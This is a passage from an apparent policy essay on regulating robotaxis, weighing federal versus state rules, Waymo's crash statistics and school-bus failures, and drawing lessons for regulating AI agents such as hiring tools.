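If NHTSA adopted a test requiring a robotaxi to stop for a school bus in 20 staged encounters, California's DMV probably could no longer require 200 encounters for a permit. The state's traffic law requiring every driver to stop for the bus should remain valid, since it applies to people and software alike. But a court might object to a state penalty that a company could avoid only by rewriting its software. State chatbot laws raise the same problem when companies can't comply without retraining the model.

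No federal standard for driving behaviour exists yet, so the states keep their powers, though Congress could take them away before there is one. In 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have barred states from regulating the design or performance of self-driving systems, but the bill died in the Senate. Early in 2026, House members circulated a new version that would have raised the limit on exempted vehicles to 90,000 a year and again restricted state rules on performance. The limit was still 2,500 when Zoox got its exemption that July.

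### Sixty-four crashes in 50 million miles

The case for replacing state rules would be stronger if robotaxis were already safer than human drivers. For one company, Waymo, the evidence is good. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024.

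It was difficult to count the same kind of crash for robotaxis and human drivers. Companies must report robotaxi crashes to NHTSA, and until 2025 these included incidents as minor as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. People usually report only serious crashes to the police, and often not even those. The researchers removed duplicate reports, incidents on private land, and cases in which a person was driving. They then read the remaining 736 accounts and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They found that 22% met that test or might have. Of these, 64 involved Waymo's cars in driverless operation, over about 50 million miles.

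| Kind of crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Expected in 50 million miles at the human rate | Waymo's actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to the police, or serious enough to be | 4.06 | 203 | 64 |
| With a non-fatal injury | 1.49 | 75 | 14 |
| Fatal | 0.022 | 1.1 | 0 |

Waymo's overall rate was 68% lower than the human rate, with a margin of error from 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

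The bottom row is weak evidence, because human drivers who covered 50 million miles at the average rate would have about a one-in-three chance of no fatal crash. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has long studied self-driving safety, said in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that it will take a billion miles to know how fatalities turn out. Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026.

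The gap also varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect how consistently people there report crashes. Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco was 76% lower than human drivers', which supports that explanation because people report injuries more reliably than dents.

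Waymo's own comparison, which runs to June 2026, finds 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers have and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, far more than the 1.27 that Teoh and colleagues count for the institute. Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and for the busier streets where its cars drive, while the institute's area includes Oakland and other surrounding places. Even with the least favourable number from each source, Waymo's own rate of 0.67 and the institute's 1.27 for human drivers, Waymo's cars had 47% fewer injury crashes. This is a rough check because the periods differ.

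Teoh and colleagues concede several weaknesses. Their judgement of what a reasonable person would report is subjective, and Waymo supplied the mileage. Nearly half of its cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that a car drives as well as a careful person. Zipper (2026) answers the question in his title, *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, with "we don't know".

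Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, relays an ethical objection too, that a drug company can't excuse deaths in an unregulated trial by saying that cancer would have killed people anyway. He finds both sides compelling. The objection is a good reason to require permission before testing, as California does, but a weaker reason to keep a car off the road once tens of millions of miles suggest that it injures fewer people than human drivers do.

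None of this evidence covers the rest of the industry. Companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its mileage in full. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says this makes it impossible to know the other companies' crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across every company that reports, a method that doesn't require mileage but can't give a crash rate. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) criticizes the lack of a common standard for companies' safety claims.

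Self-driving systems can differ enormously in safety. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It had 6 of the 14 competencies they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average person. Few people would propose carrying passengers in it, but its record shows that "self-driving cars are safer" is a claim about Waymo rather than about self-driving cars in general.

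### School buses, fire engines and the Fourth of July

Robotaxis can have a low crash rate and still make other driving errors. Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed to stop for school buses. Waymo changed its software, but reports of the problem continued, and in November 2026 federal regulators were investigating whether the change had worked, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). The inquiry covers nearly 2,900 cars. Waymo also recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its freeway service after cars drove through construction zones at speed.

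Unlike human drivers, Waymo's cars in effect share a single driver, so if one illegally passes a school bus, they may all have the same fault, and a good repair would fix them all at once. Only Waymo can make that repair. In 2025, Austin's school district asked Waymo to stay off the roads during the hours when children board and leave school buses, and Waymo declined. The city couldn't order Waymo to comply, because Texas bars cities from regulating self-driving cars.

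San Francisco's complaints are mostly about stopped cars. On the Fourth of July in 2026, dozens of Waymos sat motionless in heavy traffic. Others had malfunctioned during a power cut. DiFeliciantonio (2026) notes in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* that Mayor Daniel Lurie came into office praising Waymo's expansion as good for the city. That July, he urged the state to supervise robotaxis more strictly and backed a bill in Congress.

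A federal bill from Representative Kevin Mullin would require robotaxi companies to give emergency services a standard response plan and run a 24-hour hotline. It would also let officials draw a digital boundary to keep robotaxis out of an emergency scene, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). Waymo supports the bill, which isn't surprising, since it already does much of what the bill requires and its newer rivals may not. San Francisco's fire chief said much of this is already in place in his city, so the bill would probably change more elsewhere.

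An earlier Mullin bill would require companies to report when a car stops without warning or blocks an emergency crew (Maxwell, 2026, *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*). This would fill a gap in the data, because a robotaxi that delays an ambulance for four minutes without hitting anything needn't appear in crash statistics, even though the patient may suffer the most.

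Since 1 July 2026, police in California have been able to cite the company for a traffic violation when its car has no driver, and the DMV can issue a notice of non-compliance. The company must report the details within 72 hours, or 24 in more serious cases. City officers can now record an incident, but the state still decides what happens to the permit.

### AI agents that do the whole job

The hiring tool in the earlier examples ranks applicants and leaves the choice to a recruiter. An AI agent could read the applications, interview candidates by chat, send the rejections and give the employer three names. The employer would then be more like a passenger than a driver, choosing the destination but having little control over the route.

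If the agent's developer sells it directly to employers and runs it on its own servers, it is in Waymo's position. Rules for the model, the service or the company would all fall on the same firm, so the choice of trigger matters less. A legislature could give that firm a duty without settling where the model ends and the service begins, though it would still have to decide what the duty is. A threshold based on training compute could also miss the firm altogether, as it misses a capable small model today.

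The roles separate again when another company sells the ride. In 2025 Waymo began offering its cars in Austin and Atlanta through Uber's app. Uber doesn't control the driving, so holding it responsible when a car fails to stop for a school bus would achieve little. It does know who the passengers are and how long they wait. A recruitment firm that rents an agent from a developer would be in a similar position. It could fairly be held responsible for what it tells applicants and the criteria it sets, and the developer for how the agent applies them.

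Human supervision is a poor substitute for settling this. The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had a backup driver, and prosecutors charged her, not Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment. A law requiring a person to watch an AI agent may produce someone to blame without preventing much harm, especially if the agent is right so often that the person stops paying attention. Colorado's requirement that a human reviewer be able to overturn a rejection is better designed, because the reviewer examines a particular decision after a complaint.

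Robotaxis are much easier to regulate than AI agents in one respect. Driving is a single task, with traffic laws that define mistakes and police records that show how often people make them. No such baseline exists for agents that do office work. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois require companies to report serious incidents but, like the federal crash rules, don't require them to report how much their systems are used. Two developers that each reported ten incidents would look the same to regulators even if one had run a million tasks and the other a hundred million, a hundredfold difference in rate. Waymo's record could be checked only because the company chose to publish how many miles its cars had driven.

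### What a service rule can still do

When the product makes the driving decisions, a rule on the service has less effect on how the car drives, but it still governs things that no driving test would measure.

The first considerations are where and when a robotaxi operates. A robotaxi that passes every federal test may still be a nuisance outside a fire station, and one with an unrepaired fault may be harmless at midnight but dangerous when school ends. The state, or a city if the state let it, could address these problems without regulating the software.

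Ride-hailing cars in San Francisco replaced only about one other car for every three they added. If robotaxis likewise drove three miles for every human mile they displaced, those three miles would cause about 44% fewer injury crashes than the one human mile, at the rates Teoh and colleagues found. The researchers warn that extra traffic could reduce or reverse the safety benefit, but by their own figures reversing it would take more than five robotaxi miles per human mile. Streets would therefore more likely become safer but slower. Vehicle standards don't address the added traffic, because it can slow streets even if every car drives perfectly. The federal limit of 2,500 vehicles a year applies only to exempted designs, and Waymo's cars don't need an exemption because they have steering wheels.

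Insurance gets simpler in one way, because the company must show that it can pay claims and California no longer has to worry whether a part-time driver's own policy will. But a victim has to prove a case with evidence about software instead of a driver's carelessness, which costs more. The politics are bitter. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, calls the industry that profits from crashes the biggest obstacle to safer cars. Whatever the lawyers' motives, federal driving standards would make it more important to keep the right to sue, because a car can pass a test and still injure somebody.

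Access is the issue that most needs a rule. Disability-rights groups supported Zoox's exemption, and a blind passenger gains a great deal from a car that needs no driver. But a wheelchair user may lose out, because nobody is there to lower a ramp or fasten the chair. Without a rule, companies may also favour the neighbourhoods that pay best. When passengers moved from taxis to Uber, the duty to provide accessible cars stayed with the taxi licence. The same will happen with driverless cars unless the state attaches that duty to carrying passengers, whether a person or a machine drives.

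The three positions on AI lead to different predictions about what happens next. Supporters of use-based regulation would expect the lasting disputes to be local, like San Francisco's, and to continue however good the software gets. The Fourth of July jam fits that well. Supporters of model-based regulation would expect licensing the driver to turn into testing the product, and one flaw to appear throughout a fleet. NHTSA's plan and the school bus problem fit that too, though driving is far easier for agencies to test than a model with thousands of uses. Supporters of company-based regulation would look at how Waymo handles the failed repair. Cruise took weeks to correct its software fault, but the omissions in its reports did it far more harm. If Waymo promptly tells regulators what its cars are still doing around school buses, it may keep its permits even though its fault has lasted much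 longer.
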